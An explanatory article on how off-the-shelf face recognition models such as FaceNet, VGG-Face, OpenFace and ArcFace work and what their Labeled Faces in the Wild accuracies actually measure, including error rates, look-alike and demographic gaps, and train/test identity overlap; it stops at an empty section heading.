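# How Off-the-Shelf Face Recognition Models Perform on Real-World Images

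## How do these models decide whether two photographs show the same person?

Face recognition software is used to identify a person from their face or to check whether two images show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to compare travellers with their passport photographs, and police forces use it to search collections of mugshots. Since about 2014, most such software has been based on deep neural networks, which are large mathematical functions containing adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a computer adjusts these weights step by step using a great many example photographs. This takes more data and computing time than most developers have, so they download and build on "off-the-shelf" models, whose weights somebody else has already trained.

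Four such models appear often in tutorials, products and research: FaceNet from Google, VGG-Face from the University of Oxford, OpenFace from Carnegie Mellon University, and ArcFace from Imperial College London and the open-source project InsightFace. Their creators reported accuracies between about 93% and 99.8% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 benchmark of web photographs. The models differ in size, training data and learning method, but none needs a list of the people it will be used on. Each takes in one cropped face and outputs a list of numbers, and much simpler software then compares the lists for two faces.

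### From two photographs to one answer

Suppose someone wants to know whether photograph A, from a passport, and photograph B, from a party, show the same person. The pipeline, the chain of software from image to answer, begins with detection. A detector, usually a separate program from the recognition model, searches each photograph for a face and marks its position and landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes. If the detector finds nothing, the recognition model has no face to work on. This happens even on the LFW benchmark. OpenFace's *Models and Accuracies* reports that dlib, the toolkit OpenFace uses for this step, failed to find a face or its landmarks in 58 of LFW's 13,233 images, so the developers used ready-aligned copies of those photographs instead.

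Next, software aligns the face by rotating, scaling and cropping it so that its features sit in standard positions. OpenFace's alignment code, for instance, makes every face the same size, such as 96×96 pixels, with the eyes and nose in the same place. This step can greatly affect accuracy. Google's researchers measured FaceNet at 98.87% on LFW with a plain crop and at 99.63% with extra alignment, which is about a third as many errors. *Deep Face Recognition*, the VGG-Face paper by Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman, lists both results.

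The photograph also has to be cropped the same way as the training images. OpenFace's earliest model needs the inner corners of the eyes and the bottom lip at fixed points, while its later models need the outer corners and the nose there. MatConvNet's *Pretrained models* page, which offers VGG-Face for download, warns that even small differences in preprocessing can have "a non-negligible effect on the results".

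The recognition network then converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face in all later steps. ArcFace, for example, converts a crop of 112×112 pixels in three colours, which holds 37,632 numbers, into an embedding of 512. A single number in the embedding does not usually correspond to a recognisable feature, such as the width of the nose. Training teaches the network to produce embeddings that tend to be closer together for photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people. Each network arranges its embeddings differently, so comparing embeddings from different models is meaningless. OpenFace's developers warn that this applies even to different versions of their own model.

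Real embeddings are too long to print, but three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the network gives (3, 4, 0) for photograph A and (1, 2, 2) for photograph B. The software divides each list by its length (the square root of the sum of the squares), so that only its direction counts. A has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0). B has length 3 and becomes (0.33, 0.67, 0.67). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the similarity score:

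0.6 × 0.33 + 0.8 × 0.67 + 0 × 0.67 = 0.73

This is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, here about 43°. Embeddings that point in the same direction would score 1, and embeddings at a right angle would score 0. A photograph C of somebody else, with the embedding (2, −1, 2), scores 0.13 against A, an angle of 82°. Some programs report a distance instead. For embeddings of length 1 the two measures are equivalent, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. The squared distance is 0.53 between A and B and 1.73 between A and C.

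The model only produces the score. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the system declares a match. At a threshold of 0.5, A and B match but A and C do not, while at 0.75 none of the photographs match.

### Error rates and operating points

Comparing two images in this way is called verification, or 1:1 comparison. A phone does this when it checks whether the face in front of it is its owner's. Identification, or 1:N search, compares one image (the probe) with every image in a database (the gallery) and returns the highest-scoring candidates. Police searches work this way. Both methods use the same embeddings and scores, but a search has many more chances for error because it makes many more comparisons.

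A verification system can wrongly accept two different people (an impostor pair) or wrongly reject two images of one person (a genuine pair). The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that the system declares a match, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that it declares different people. Take a toy test in which four genuine pairs score 0.82, 0.73, 0.64 and 0.41, and five impostor pairs score 0.52, 0.30, 0.13, 0.05 and −0.02. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

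| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 8 of 9 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 7 of 9 |
| 0.60 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 8 of 9 |

Thresholds of 0.40 and 0.60 both give 89% accuracy, but they suit different uses. A program that sorts holiday pictures can tolerate an occasional false match, while a bank would rather reject a real customer and ask them to try again than accept a false match.

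For this reason, engineers usually state the threshold at which a system runs, called its operating point, and identify it by the false match rate it is set to give. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues tested their best model on IJB-C, a benchmark that compares sets of images and video frames. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the model accepted 95.6% of genuine comparisons, so its FNMR was 4.4%. IJB-C contains 19,557 genuine comparisons and about 15.6 million impostor ones, so the model missed about 860 genuine matches and accepted about 1,560 false ones. These two counts are more informative than a single percentage of correct answers.

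Another summary, the AUC, does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine pair scores higher than a randomly chosen impostor pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the toy test, the genuine pair scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible comparisons (the exception is 0.41 against 0.52), so the AUC is 0.95. The name stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots accepted genuine pairs against accepted impostor pairs as the threshold changes. A model with a high AUC can still perform badly in use if its threshold is poorly set. On LFW, the default OpenFace model has an AUC of 0.973 and an accuracy of 92.92%.

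In identification, the false match rate applies to every comparison, so a system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 that searches a gallery of 10,000 strangers will average about one false match per search. If the system returns the top candidate without applying a threshold, it will always return somebody, even when the person in the probe photo is not in the gallery.

### FaceNet and the triplet loss

The gap between genuine and impostor scores depends on training, which differs across the four models. During training, a computer calculates a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's current output is, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The choice of loss determines what the network learns to separate.

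Florian Schroff, Dmitry Kalenichenko and James Philbin of Google published FaceNet in 2015. They trained it on some 200 million photographs of eight million people, a private collection almost three orders of magnitude larger than any public one of the time by the estimate of Parkhi and colleagues. Earlier systems had typically trained a network to name the people in its training set and then added further stages to turn it into a tool for comparing strangers. FaceNet's creators trained the embedding directly. They showed the network three images at a time: an anchor a, a positive p (the same person as the anchor) and a negative n (somebody else). Writing f for the network and α for a fixed margin, the loss for one triplet is

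max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

The loss is zero when the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is by at least the margin, which was 0.2 in FaceNet. Photographs A, B and C from the example above meet this condition, since 0.53 − 1.73 + 0.2 is below zero, so this triplet would not change the network's weights. If C had been at a squared distance of 0.65 from A, the loss would have been 0.08 and the weights would have changed.

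Most randomly drawn triplets are useless for training. Training FaceNet therefore required a continual search for negatives that lay inside the margin but were not close enough to derail the process. Deng and colleagues' main complaint about the method is that the number of possible triplets rises steeply as a dataset grows, and good ones are hard to find.

### VGG-Face and classification

Omkar Parkhi, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman, of Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, wanted to show in 2015 that a university could come close to Google's results with far less data. They assembled 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people, using weak classifiers to rank the candidate images so that human annotators had less to check. Then they trained a network to solve an ordinary classification problem: given a photograph, say which of the 2,622 people it shows. The network computes a score z for each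 person, and the softmax loss for a photograph of person y is

−log( exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_j) )

where the sum runs over all the people in the training set. The loss is small when the right person's score stands well above the rest.

The useful layer is the one just before the final layer, which classifies the 2,622 training identities, because its 4,096 numbers also describe unfamiliar faces fairly well. The softmax loss trains the network to tell the training identities apart, but it doesn't directly train it to place photographs of one person close together, and verification measures that closeness. Parkhi and colleagues therefore added metric learning, which trains on the distances themselves. They froze the network and used a triplet loss to learn a projection from the 4,096 numbers down to 1,024. This raised their accuracy on YouTube Faces, a benchmark of video clips, from 91.6% to 97.3%.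 Their main reported accuracy on LFW was 98.95%.

### OpenFace, a small public imitation of FaceNet

In *OpenFace*, Amos, Ludwiczuk and Satyanarayanan (2016) tried to narrow the gap between publicly available and private face recognition systems, with mobile applications in mind. They used FaceNet's triplet loss and 128-number embedding, and trained on roughly half a million images from two public collections, CASIA-WebFace and FaceScrub. Their default network has about 3.7 million parameters. *VGG16*, a page from Idiap, a Swiss research institute that has tested several of these models, lists almost 135 million for VGG-Face.

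OpenFace's history shows how much the details of training matter. The project's first model scored 76.1% on LFW, while version 0.2.0 scored 92.9% with a smaller network. OpenFace (2016) attributes the improvement to better training techniques, which also cut the training time from a week to a day.

### ArcFace and the angular margin

Jiankang Deng, Jia Guo, Niannan Xue and Stefanos Zafeiriou published ArcFace in 2019. They returned to classification and changed the loss so that it acts on angles, the same quantity that the similarity score measures later on. For each person j in the training set, the last layer of the network holds a list of 512 weights that serves as a kind of centre for that person's photographs. ArcFace scales every embedding and every centre to a fixed length, which leaves only the angle θ_j between them. Then it adds a penalty m to the angle for the correct person y:

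−log( exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / [exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ exp(s·cos θ_j)] )

The sum here runs over everybody except y. The scale s is 64 and the margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 29°.

For example, a photograph might lie 60° from its own person's centre and 70° from the nearest other person's. Without the margin, the two scores are 64 × cos 60° = 32 and 64 × cos 70° = 21.9. The softmax turns that gap into a probability of more than 99.99% for the right person, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. With the margin, the right person's score becomes 64 × cos(60° + 28.65°), about 1.5, which is far below the other person's. The loss is now large, and training keeps moving the photograph towards its own centre until that angle is at least 29° smaller than the angle to the other centre, which in this case means below roughly 41°. The margin therefore makes the network separate people more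 widely than the training set requires, because it will need that wider separation to tell apart people it was not trained on.

Deng and colleagues compared the losses using the same network design and the same training set of half a million images. On LFW, the ArcFace loss reached 99.53%, ordinary softmax 99.08% and a triplet loss 98.98%. The gap was wider on CFP-FP, a benchmark that pairs frontal views with profiles, where ArcFace reached 95.56%, softmax 94.39% and the triplet loss 91.90%. The triplet loss may have fallen behind because it separated different people less. On LFW, a photograph lay on average about 28° from its person's centre under both ArcFace and the triplet loss, but the nearest other person's centre was 67° away under ArcFace and only 56° away under the triplet loss.

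ArcFace's inventors ran these experiments themselves, and triplet training is sensitive to how the triplets are chosen, so the comparison may overstate ArcFace's advantage somewhat. Still, it suggests that FaceNet's 99.63% depended heavily on its 200 million photographs. ArcFace's published 99.83% likewise comes from a deeper network and a larger training set, MS1MV2, which is a cleaned-up version of Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M collection.

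| Model | Year | Training data | Embedding size | Input crop (pixels) | Published LFW accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 2015 | 200 million images, 8 million people (private) | 128 | 96×96 to 224×224 | 99.63% |
| VGG-Face | 2015 | 2.6 million images, 2,622 people | 4,096, or 1,024 after metric learning | 224×224 | 98.95% |
| OpenFace | 2016 | CASIA-WebFace and FaceScrub, about 0.5 million images | 128 | 96×96 | 92.92% |
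| ArcFace | 2019 | MS1MV2, 5.8 million images, 85,000 people | 512 | 112×112 | 99.83% |

### Whose weights are on the shelf?

Google never released the FaceNet model in the table or the photographs used to train it, as Idiap's *Resnet V1 trained by David Sandberg* points out. Most people who install "FaceNet" today get an open-source version that David Sandberg, a programmer, wrote and trained on public data. Idiap's researchers called it the closest open-source implementation and used a model that Sandberg had trained on MS-Celeb-1M, with an LFW accuracy of 99.2%. A later model trained on CASIA-WebFace reached 99.05%, and another trained on VGGFace2, Oxford's successor to its first collection, reached 99.65%.

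Sandberg's network has a different architecture from the original FaceNet, and the 2018 models give 512 numbers instead of 128. Sandberg found that a softmax loss gave the best results and trained these models with it, so the best-known "FaceNet" weights do not come from the triplet loss that made FaceNet famous. Copies of these weights also circulate under other names. The weights in facenet-pytorch's *Pretrained Pytorch face detection and recognition models*, a popular package for the PyTorch programming framework, are a port of Sandberg's, and facenet-pytorch repeats the LFW figures for both 2018 models.

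VGG-Face has official weights, but they may not be the ones that produced the published figure. When OpenFace's *Models and Accuracies* was written, Oxford had released only the softmax network, which OpenFace lists at 97.27% on LFW, and not the triplet-trained version, which it lists at 99.13%. MatConvNet's instructions fit the softmax network, so anyone who follows them uses VGG-Face without its metric learning. The steps are to remove the classification layer, take the 4,096 numbers beneath it and scale them to length 1.

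ArcFace is the name of a loss, so it can refer to any network trained with that loss, whatever its size or training photographs. Deng and colleagues' own versions range from 99.41% to 99.83% on LFW. Licences also restrict business use, since InsightFace allows MS1MV2 and models trained on it to be used only for non-commercial research. UniFace, which redistributes face recognition weights, passes this restriction on to its users.

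Many developers call the models through DeepFace, an open-source Python library that runs all four through one interface, and never handle the weights themselves. The library shares its name with a network that Facebook published in 2014. Some of the library's models are re-implementations, because the original researchers had released an architecture without trained weights.

The OpenFace face recognition model shares its name with an unrelated toolkit for analysing facial behaviour. The toolkit locates facial landmarks and estimates head pose, gaze direction and the movements of individual facial muscles, but it does not identify people. A reader who finds a paper that "used OpenFace" has to check which program the paper used.

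None of the four is still the best available model. ArcFace overtook the other three. In a search among a million distractor images, Deng and colleagues found that it ranked the right person first 81% of the time, against 70% for FaceNet. Later researchers have mostly kept ArcFace's general scheme and changed the margin, the data or the network. MagFace (2021) and AdaFace (2022) adapt the margin to the quality of each image, which helps with blurred and low-resolution faces. Newer models also often replace the convolutional network with a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The older four are still widely used because they are free to download, run on modest hardware (OpenFace needs about 59 milliseconds per face on an ordinary processor), and have years of published results for comparison. InsightFace's *ArcFace* calls the method a widely used strong baseline. Although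 this is a developer describing its own product, researchers do still often measure new models against ArcFace. Embeddings from different models are also incompatible, so an operator who switches has to recompute the embedding of every stored photograph and choose a new threshold.

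## What does an accuracy figure on Labeled Faces in the Wild measure?

The published accuracies of the four models all come from the same 6,000 pairs of news photographs. Half the pairs show the same person twice, and half show two different people. An LFW accuracy is the percentage of these pairs that a model classifies correctly, using a threshold fitted to other pairs of the same kind. How well this figure predicts accuracy on other photographs depends on where the pairs came from and how many there are.

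### News photographs that a detector could find

In *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (2007), Huang, Ramesh and colleagues set out to test face recognition on photographs taken for other purposes. Most earlier collections came from small research teams who photographed volunteers and controlled the pose, lighting and expression. Huang and colleagues instead used captioned news photographs from a Berkeley collection, where a program had matched names in the captions to faces with about 77% accuracy.

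The researchers who built Labeled Faces in the Wild ran the Viola-Jones detector, a fast face finder from the early 2000s, on every source photograph. They checked its output by hand and removed non-faces, faces they could not name, and duplicate photographs. They cropped the remaining faces with a wide margin and resized them to 250×250 pixels. This left 13,233 images of 5,749 people, mostly politicians, athletes and other public figures. Only 1,680 of these people have more than one image, and George W. Bush has the most.

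This procedure excluded many difficult images. News editors rarely print very dark photographs, and Huang and colleagues acknowledged that LFW has few images in extreme lighting. LFW also leaves out any face that the Viola-Jones detector missed. The detector was designed for frontal faces, so it missed most side views and most faces seen from above or below. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a 2016 survey by Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues of results on the benchmark, reports that most of the faces are within 20 degrees of frontal.

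### Six thousand pairs in ten folds

For the test, Huang and colleagues randomly divided the people into ten groups, called folds, so that nobody appears in more than one. Each fold has 300 genuine pairs and 300 impostor pairs. To make a genuine pair, their program picked a person with at least two images, then two of those images. Everyone eligible was equally likely to be picked, so Bush does not dominate the test. To make an impostor pair, it picked two people at random and one image of each.

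A researcher finds the threshold that works best on nine folds, applies it to the tenth, and repeats this until every fold has been tested. The reported accuracy is the average of the ten results. In 2007 researchers also trained their models on the nine folds, but that is too little data for a deep network. The four models fall under later rules that Huang and Learned-Miller (2014) named "unrestricted with labeled outside data" in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. These rules allow training on any photographs except those of people in the test set, which is hard to ensure with millions of web images.

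So for the four models, the nine folds serve only to set the threshold. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) reports a squared-distance threshold of 1.242 in nine of the ten rounds and 1.256 in the other. The first is equivalent to a cosine of about 0.38.

Users of the model do not usually have 5,400 labelled pairs from their own cameras to set the threshold this well. The best threshold for LFW is also chosen as if genuine and impostor pairs were equally common and both types of error equally serious, which is rarely true in use.

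### Counting the errors

With 6,000 pairs, one pair is worth about 0.017 percentage points. The published accuracies are easier to compare as error counts:

| Model | LFW accuracy | Errors in 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFace | 92.92% | about 425 |
| VGG-Face | 98.95% | 63 |
| FaceNet | 99.63% | about 22 |
| ArcFace | 99.83% | about 10 |

Of FaceNet's 22 errors, 13 were pairs labeled genuine that it rejected, and nine were impostor pairs that it accepted. One of the rejected pairs includes Nicole Kidman in a false nose, made up as Virginia Woolf for the film *The Hours*. Five of the other rejected pairs are mislabeled in LFW and show two different people, so the test counted FaceNet's correct answers as errors.

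The Labeled Faces in the Wild home page lists the known mistakes. For example, one photograph labelled as the skier Janica Kostelic shows her rival Anja Paerson, and the name Jim O'Brien covers two different men. The page gives the number of mislabelled genuine pairs as six but lists seven. The 2016 survey counted five, and the maintainers added the other two later. They have left the errors in place so that new scores remain comparable with old ones.

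A model that judged every pair of faces correctly would therefore score 5,993 out of 6,000, or 99.88%. Learned-Miller and colleagues point out that a model that scores higher than this has probably been fitted to the test data in some way. As few as three of ArcFace's ten errors may be real mistakes.

Differences near the top of the ranking are too small to be strong evidence that one model is better than another. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Techniques for Face Recognition* (2021) lists eight methods with accuracies between 99.50% and 99.83%, a range of only 20 pairs. Chance in training can account for a good part of that. *AdaCos* (2019) reports three training runs of the same network with the ArcFace loss, which scored 99.55%, 99.37% and 99.43%, or 27, 38 and 34 errors. The best and worst runs differ by 11 pairs, while FaceNet and ArcFace differ by 12. By contrast, OpenFace's 425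 errors show that it is a weaker model.

### What 3,000 impostor pairs can establish

Security systems often run at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower. Testers of biometric systems use three rules of thumb to decide how many comparisons they need to check such a rate. All three assume that the comparisons are independent.

By the rule of three, a tester who finds no errors in N comparisons can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/N. This is because a system with error rate p has probability (1 − p)^N of making no errors in N comparisons, and this probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/N.

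The rules of ten and thirty apply when a test produces errors. A count of k errors typically varies by about √k from one test to the next, so its relative uncertainty shrinks as k grows. With ten errors, the tester can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within about 50% of the observed one, and with thirty errors, within about 30%.

For a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the rules require the following numbers of impostor pairs:

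| Rule | What the tester sees | Impostor pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three | No false matches | 30,000 |
| Ten | 10 false matches | about 100,000 |
| Thirty | 30 false matches | about 300,000 |

LFW has 3,000 pairs of photos that show different people. A score with no false matches on these pairs shows only that a model's false match rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 has a 22% chance of achieving that score, so the score can't distinguish it from a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000.

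FaceNet's nine false matches give a rate of 0.3%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 0.15% to 0.5%. At 0.3%, a search through 10,000 strangers would produce about 30 false matches. FaceNet would make fewer at a stricter threshold, but LFW has too few impostor pairs to measure how many fewer.

Learned-Miller and colleagues work through a similar case, an office building with 901 people on file and a verification system that is 99% accurate. When an employee arrives, the system matches them to their own record and, on average, to those of nine colleagues. It then has to pick the right person from ten whose faces it scores as similar. If it does this half the time, which they consider impressive, its identification rate is 50%.

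The accuracies that developers quote come from the standard 6,000 pairs. The dataset's 13,233 images can be combined into 87.5 million pairs, and some researchers have built larger tests from them.

### Random impostors and look-alikes

The impostor pairs are also easy, because two people picked at random seldom look alike. If a quarter of the people in a collection are women, for example, 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 37.5%, of random pairs consist of a man and a woman. *Cross-Age LFW* (2017), which introduces a version of the benchmark with larger age gaps, notes that the two people in an LFW impostor pair often differ in sex or race. *Face Recognition via Centralized Coordinate Learning* (2018) gives estimated average age gaps of about 15 years for impostor pairs and 5 years for genuine ones. A model can reject many impostor pairs on such general differences, without having to tell similar faces apart.

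Fine-Grained LFW, also known as Similar-Looking LFW, removes this advantage. Its creators kept the genuine pairs and asked crowd workers to search the same photographs for 3,000 pairs of different people who looked alike. They had in mind an impostor who deliberately seeks out a victim with a similar face. Large databases create the same difficulty even when nobody seeks out a lookalike, because the more people they contain, the more likely it is that one of them resembles the person in the probe image.

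In *Fine-grained face verification* (2017), human accuracy fell from 99.85% on the original pairs to 92.03% on the new ones, and the accuracy of the algorithms tested fell by about 10 to 20%. *Face Recognition via Centralized Coordinate Learning* lists VGG-Face at 85.78%. Later networks lost much less. For *Loss Function Search for Face Recognition* (2020), researchers trained the same network with the ArcFace loss on a small and a large collection, after removing people who also appear in the test sets:

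| Who or what was tested | Training images | LFW | Fine-Grained LFW | Errors in 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 99.85% | 92.03% | 9 → 478 |
| VGG-Face | 2.6 million | 98.95% | 85.78% | 63 → 853 |
| ArcFace loss, small collection | 0.43 million | 99.00% | 96.29% | 60 → 223 |
| ArcFace loss, large collection | 3.28 million | 99.69% | 99.26% | 19 → 44 |

The two VGG-Face scores come from different research teams, who may not have used the same version of the model, so the size of its drop is uncertain. The ArcFace rows are a cleaner comparison. LFW scores show little of the difference between VGG-Face and the smaller ArcFace network. The two make 63 and 60 errors on LFW, but on look-alikes VGG-Face makes nearly four times as many as the ArcFace network.

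The larger ArcFace network did far better than people on the look-alikes, so resemblance alone no longer makes a good model fail. Its errors still more than doubled. Since both tests use the same genuine pairs, the increase must come from the look-alikes, either directly or by changing the threshold.

### The maintainers' warning

In a disclaimer on its home page, LFW's maintainers warn that the collection has very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and relatively few women, and that many ethnic groups have little or no representation. Only a small part of it has poor lighting, extreme poses, heavily covered faces or low resolution. They add that little can be inferred about 1:N search from verification results. They write that they published LFW to help research, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment".

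The warning about groups is partly about small sample sizes. If only 100 of the impostor pairs showed people over 70 and a model made no mistakes on them, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3% on its false match rate for that group, which is far too loose for any security use.

Tests on other photographs suggest that the gaps matter. The larger ArcFace network in *Loss Function Search for Face Recognition* scored 99.69% on LFW. The paper also tested it on RFW, which measures racial bias with a separate set of faces for each of four groups. The network scored 98.99% on the Caucasian set, 94.00% on the African set and 93.49% on both the Indian and the Asian sets. Its error rate was therefore about six times as high on the other three sets as on the Caucasian set, a difference that the LFW score does not show.

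Image quality can matter even more. *Octuplet Loss* (2022) reports that another network trained with the ArcFace loss scores 99.50% on LFW but 74.22% on XQLFW, a variant in which the two images of a pair differ greatly in quality. Errors rise from 30 to about 1,550, while guessing would give 3,000.

The Chinese company Megvii trained its Face++ system on five million photographs and reached 99.50% accuracy on LFW. Learned-Miller and colleagues report that Megvii's researchers then found that the system did less well in a real security check.

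### What LFW is still good for

LFW changed the field by giving researchers a free, standard test with uncontrolled images. Before 2007, researchers mostly studied one difficulty at a time, with collections that varied only the lighting or only the pose. Methods that handled one kind of variation often failed when several occurred together, and by 2006 some systems were close to perfect on the controlled collections but still did badly on everyday photographs. Accuracy on LFW rose quickly. Learned-Miller and colleagues record 76.18% for a combined system in 2008, about 85% in 2009, the first result above 90% in 2011 and 97.35% for Facebook's DeepFace network in 2014. FaceNet reached 99.63% in 2015. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) still calls LFW a key benchmark.

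It also remains a useful check on whether a pipeline works. FaceNet's large gain from extra alignment showed that the score is sensitive to how the software prepares a face. Suppose a developer installs a model with a published accuracy of 99.65% and measures 97%. That is 180 errors instead of 21, too large a difference to be due to chance. The likely causes are a wrong crop, red and blue channels in the wrong order, or the wrong weights file. At OpenFace's 59 milliseconds per face, an ordinary processor can run the check on all 13,233 images in about 13 minutes.

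## How much do scores owe to test subjects who were also in the training data?

LFW's rules forbid developers to train on people who appear in the test, but ArcFace's published LFW accuracy of 99.83% came from a model trained on MS1MV2, which contains nearly half of them. Retraining experiments suggest this overlap adds at most a few hundredths of a percentage point to LFW accuracy. The effect may be much larger at the strict thresholds that security systems use, although the main evidence for that has weaknesses.

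### Why training sets and tests share people

Training a face recognition network takes many labelled photographs of each of thousands of people. Celebrities are the easiest source, because a search engine can find their photographs by name. *MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) took a million names from Freebase, a public database of facts, choosing the people mentioned most often on web pages. Its training photographs cover about 100,000 of these people, and MS1MV2 and its successor MS1MV3 are cleaned-up versions of that set. *WebFace260M* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) built a larger collection by reusing the Freebase names, adding three million from the film database IMDb and downloading photographs through Google. Many of the politicians and athletes in LFW are on the same lists.

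Guo and colleagues did not require benchmark participants to exclude the test celebrities from their training data, which was reasonable because the task was to name celebrities. But most people who pass through a border gate were never in any training set. Some researchers tried to keep test subjects out of the training data. For CASIA-WebFace, one of OpenFace's two training sets, Yi, Lei and colleagues removed 1,043 people whose names matched names in LFW (*Learning Face Representation from Scratch*, 2014).

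Overlap matters because a network learns directly from the people in its training set but has to generalise to everyone else. In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 networks and tested whether the embeddings of a person's photographs reveal that the person was in the training set. With 1,000 training identities, the best single measure separated members from non-members almost perfectly. With 100,000, its AUC was between 0.64 and 0.73, still above the 0.5 expected by chance.

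Dulhanty and Wong (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, found a modest effect on identification. ArcFace ranked the right person first for 79.71% of probes of people named in its training list and 75.73% of probes of other people.

### Retraining without the LFW subjects

In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) counted the people who appear in both LFW and MS1MV2. For each of the 12,000 images in LFW's 6,000 pairs, they found the two most similar images in MS1MV2, and human annotators judged all 24,000 matches. Of the 4,281 people in the test pairs, 2,009 (46.93%) were also in MS1MV2. For 384 LFW images, MS1MV2 contained the same photograph or a near-duplicate.

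The 2,009 people corresponded to 2,195 folders in MS1MV2, mostly because the collection splits some people across several folders. Arnold Schwarzenegger, for example, has at least three. Wu and colleagues made three training sets from MS1MV2:

- a disjoint set, without the 2,195 folders;
- an overlapping set, which keeps those folders and drops 2,195 random others;
- a cleaned overlapping set, which also merges the split folders of each LFW person.

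They trained six methods, including ArcFace, on each set with the same network design and settings. The optimistic bias is the accuracy after training on the cleaned overlapping set minus the accuracy after training on the disjoint set. They measured it on LFW and four harder variants with the same people, and reported biases of 0.04 to 1.01 percentage points. The paper labels these figures as averages over the six methods, but they almost exactly repeat the results for one method, CosFace. Averaging the six methods' published scores gives somewhat different values:

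| Test set | Reported bias (points) | Average of the six methods (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Cross-Pose LFW | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Cross-Age LFW | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Masked LFW (artificial masks) | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial LFW (noise designed to fool networks) | 0.95 | 1.02 |

On LFW, a difference of 0.04 points is two or three pairs out of 6,000. ArcFace scored higher when the people in LFW were removed from its training data, at 99.80% compared with 99.72%. The bias becomes clear only on the masked and adversarial images, where it amounts to about 40 to 60 pairs.

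Training on the uncleaned overlapping set gave no consistent advantage. Four of the six methods did slightly better with the disjoint set, averaged over LFW and its pose and age variants. This may be because the overlapping set divides some people's photographs among several folders, which trains the network to treat photographs of the same person as different people.

*What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that tested four methods, found a similar bias of 0.03 points on LFW. The bias was only 0.12 points on CFP-FP and 0.06 points on AgeDB-30, two other common benchmarks, although MS1MV2 also contains 499 of the 500 people in CFP-FP and all 388 in AgeDB-30. The follow-up also includes a test on 6,000 random pairs from MORPH, a collection of frontal photographs taken under controlled conditions. MORPH shares no people with the web-scraped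 training sets, and ArcFace still scored 99.82% on these pairs.

### Finding shared people without a hand-picked threshold

None of these experiments measured errors at a strict operating point. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) did in *Contamination at the Operating Point*. They tested networks trained on WebFace42M, which is the cleaned part of WebFace260M and has 42 million images of about two million people. Their test set was MS1MV3, which is normally used for training.

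The first step was to find the people who appear in both collections. WebFace's creators had already tried to remove the subjects of several benchmarks. *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (2021) lists LFW and IJB-C among these benchmarks and reports that the creators removed anyone whose similarity to a benchmark subject exceeded 0.7. But a fixed threshold like this has no known error rate. In a search among two million people, the best match for someone who isn't among them can still score quite high.

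Dai and colleagues measured how high the best match scores when the person is absent from the collection being searched. They took 4,000 people from WebFace42M, hid each person's own entry and searched for the best match among the rest. Half of these matches scored above 0.396 but only one in a thousand above 0.5208, so they used 0.5208 as the threshold for flagging a test subject as present in WebFace42M. They ran the search with an ArcFace network trained on a different collection, Glint360K, because a network trained on WebFace42M would be unusually good at recognising the people in it.

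The audit flagged 82,783 of the 93,431 people in MS1MV3 (88.6%), as expected, since WebFace's name list includes the list used for MS1MV3. It also flagged 510 of the 3,567 subjects in IJB-C (14.3%), including 148 above the 0.7 limit that should have excluded them. In LFW, the share of people flagged was close to the audit's false-alarm rate. In masked-face benchmarks, the audit flagged 60.0% and 49.3% of the people in two collections scraped from celebrity lists, but at most 0.3% in three collections whose makers had photographed volunteers or other ordinary people.

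### Removing them from the test only

Next, Dai and colleagues removed the flagged people from MS1MV3 and merged labels that seemed to belong to the same person. This left 10,102 people. They did not change the networks, but they did set a new threshold for the smaller test at each false match rate. For their main network, a large vision transformer, the FNMR rose steeply:

| False match rate | FNMR, all people | FNMR, remaining people | Increase |
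|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in a million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

As a control, 20 random groups of the same size were drawn from the full set. At a false match rate of 1 in a million, their FNMR ranged from 1.24% to 1.87%, so the small size of the cleaned test does not explain the increase. The FNMR of an off-the-shelf InsightFace network, trained on 600,000 WebFace identities, rose from 4.43% on the full test to 29.06% on the cleaned one. Its error rate was 3.2 times that of the large transformer on the full test but only 1.5 times on the cleaned test. Overlap can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as individual scores.

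### How the threshold moves

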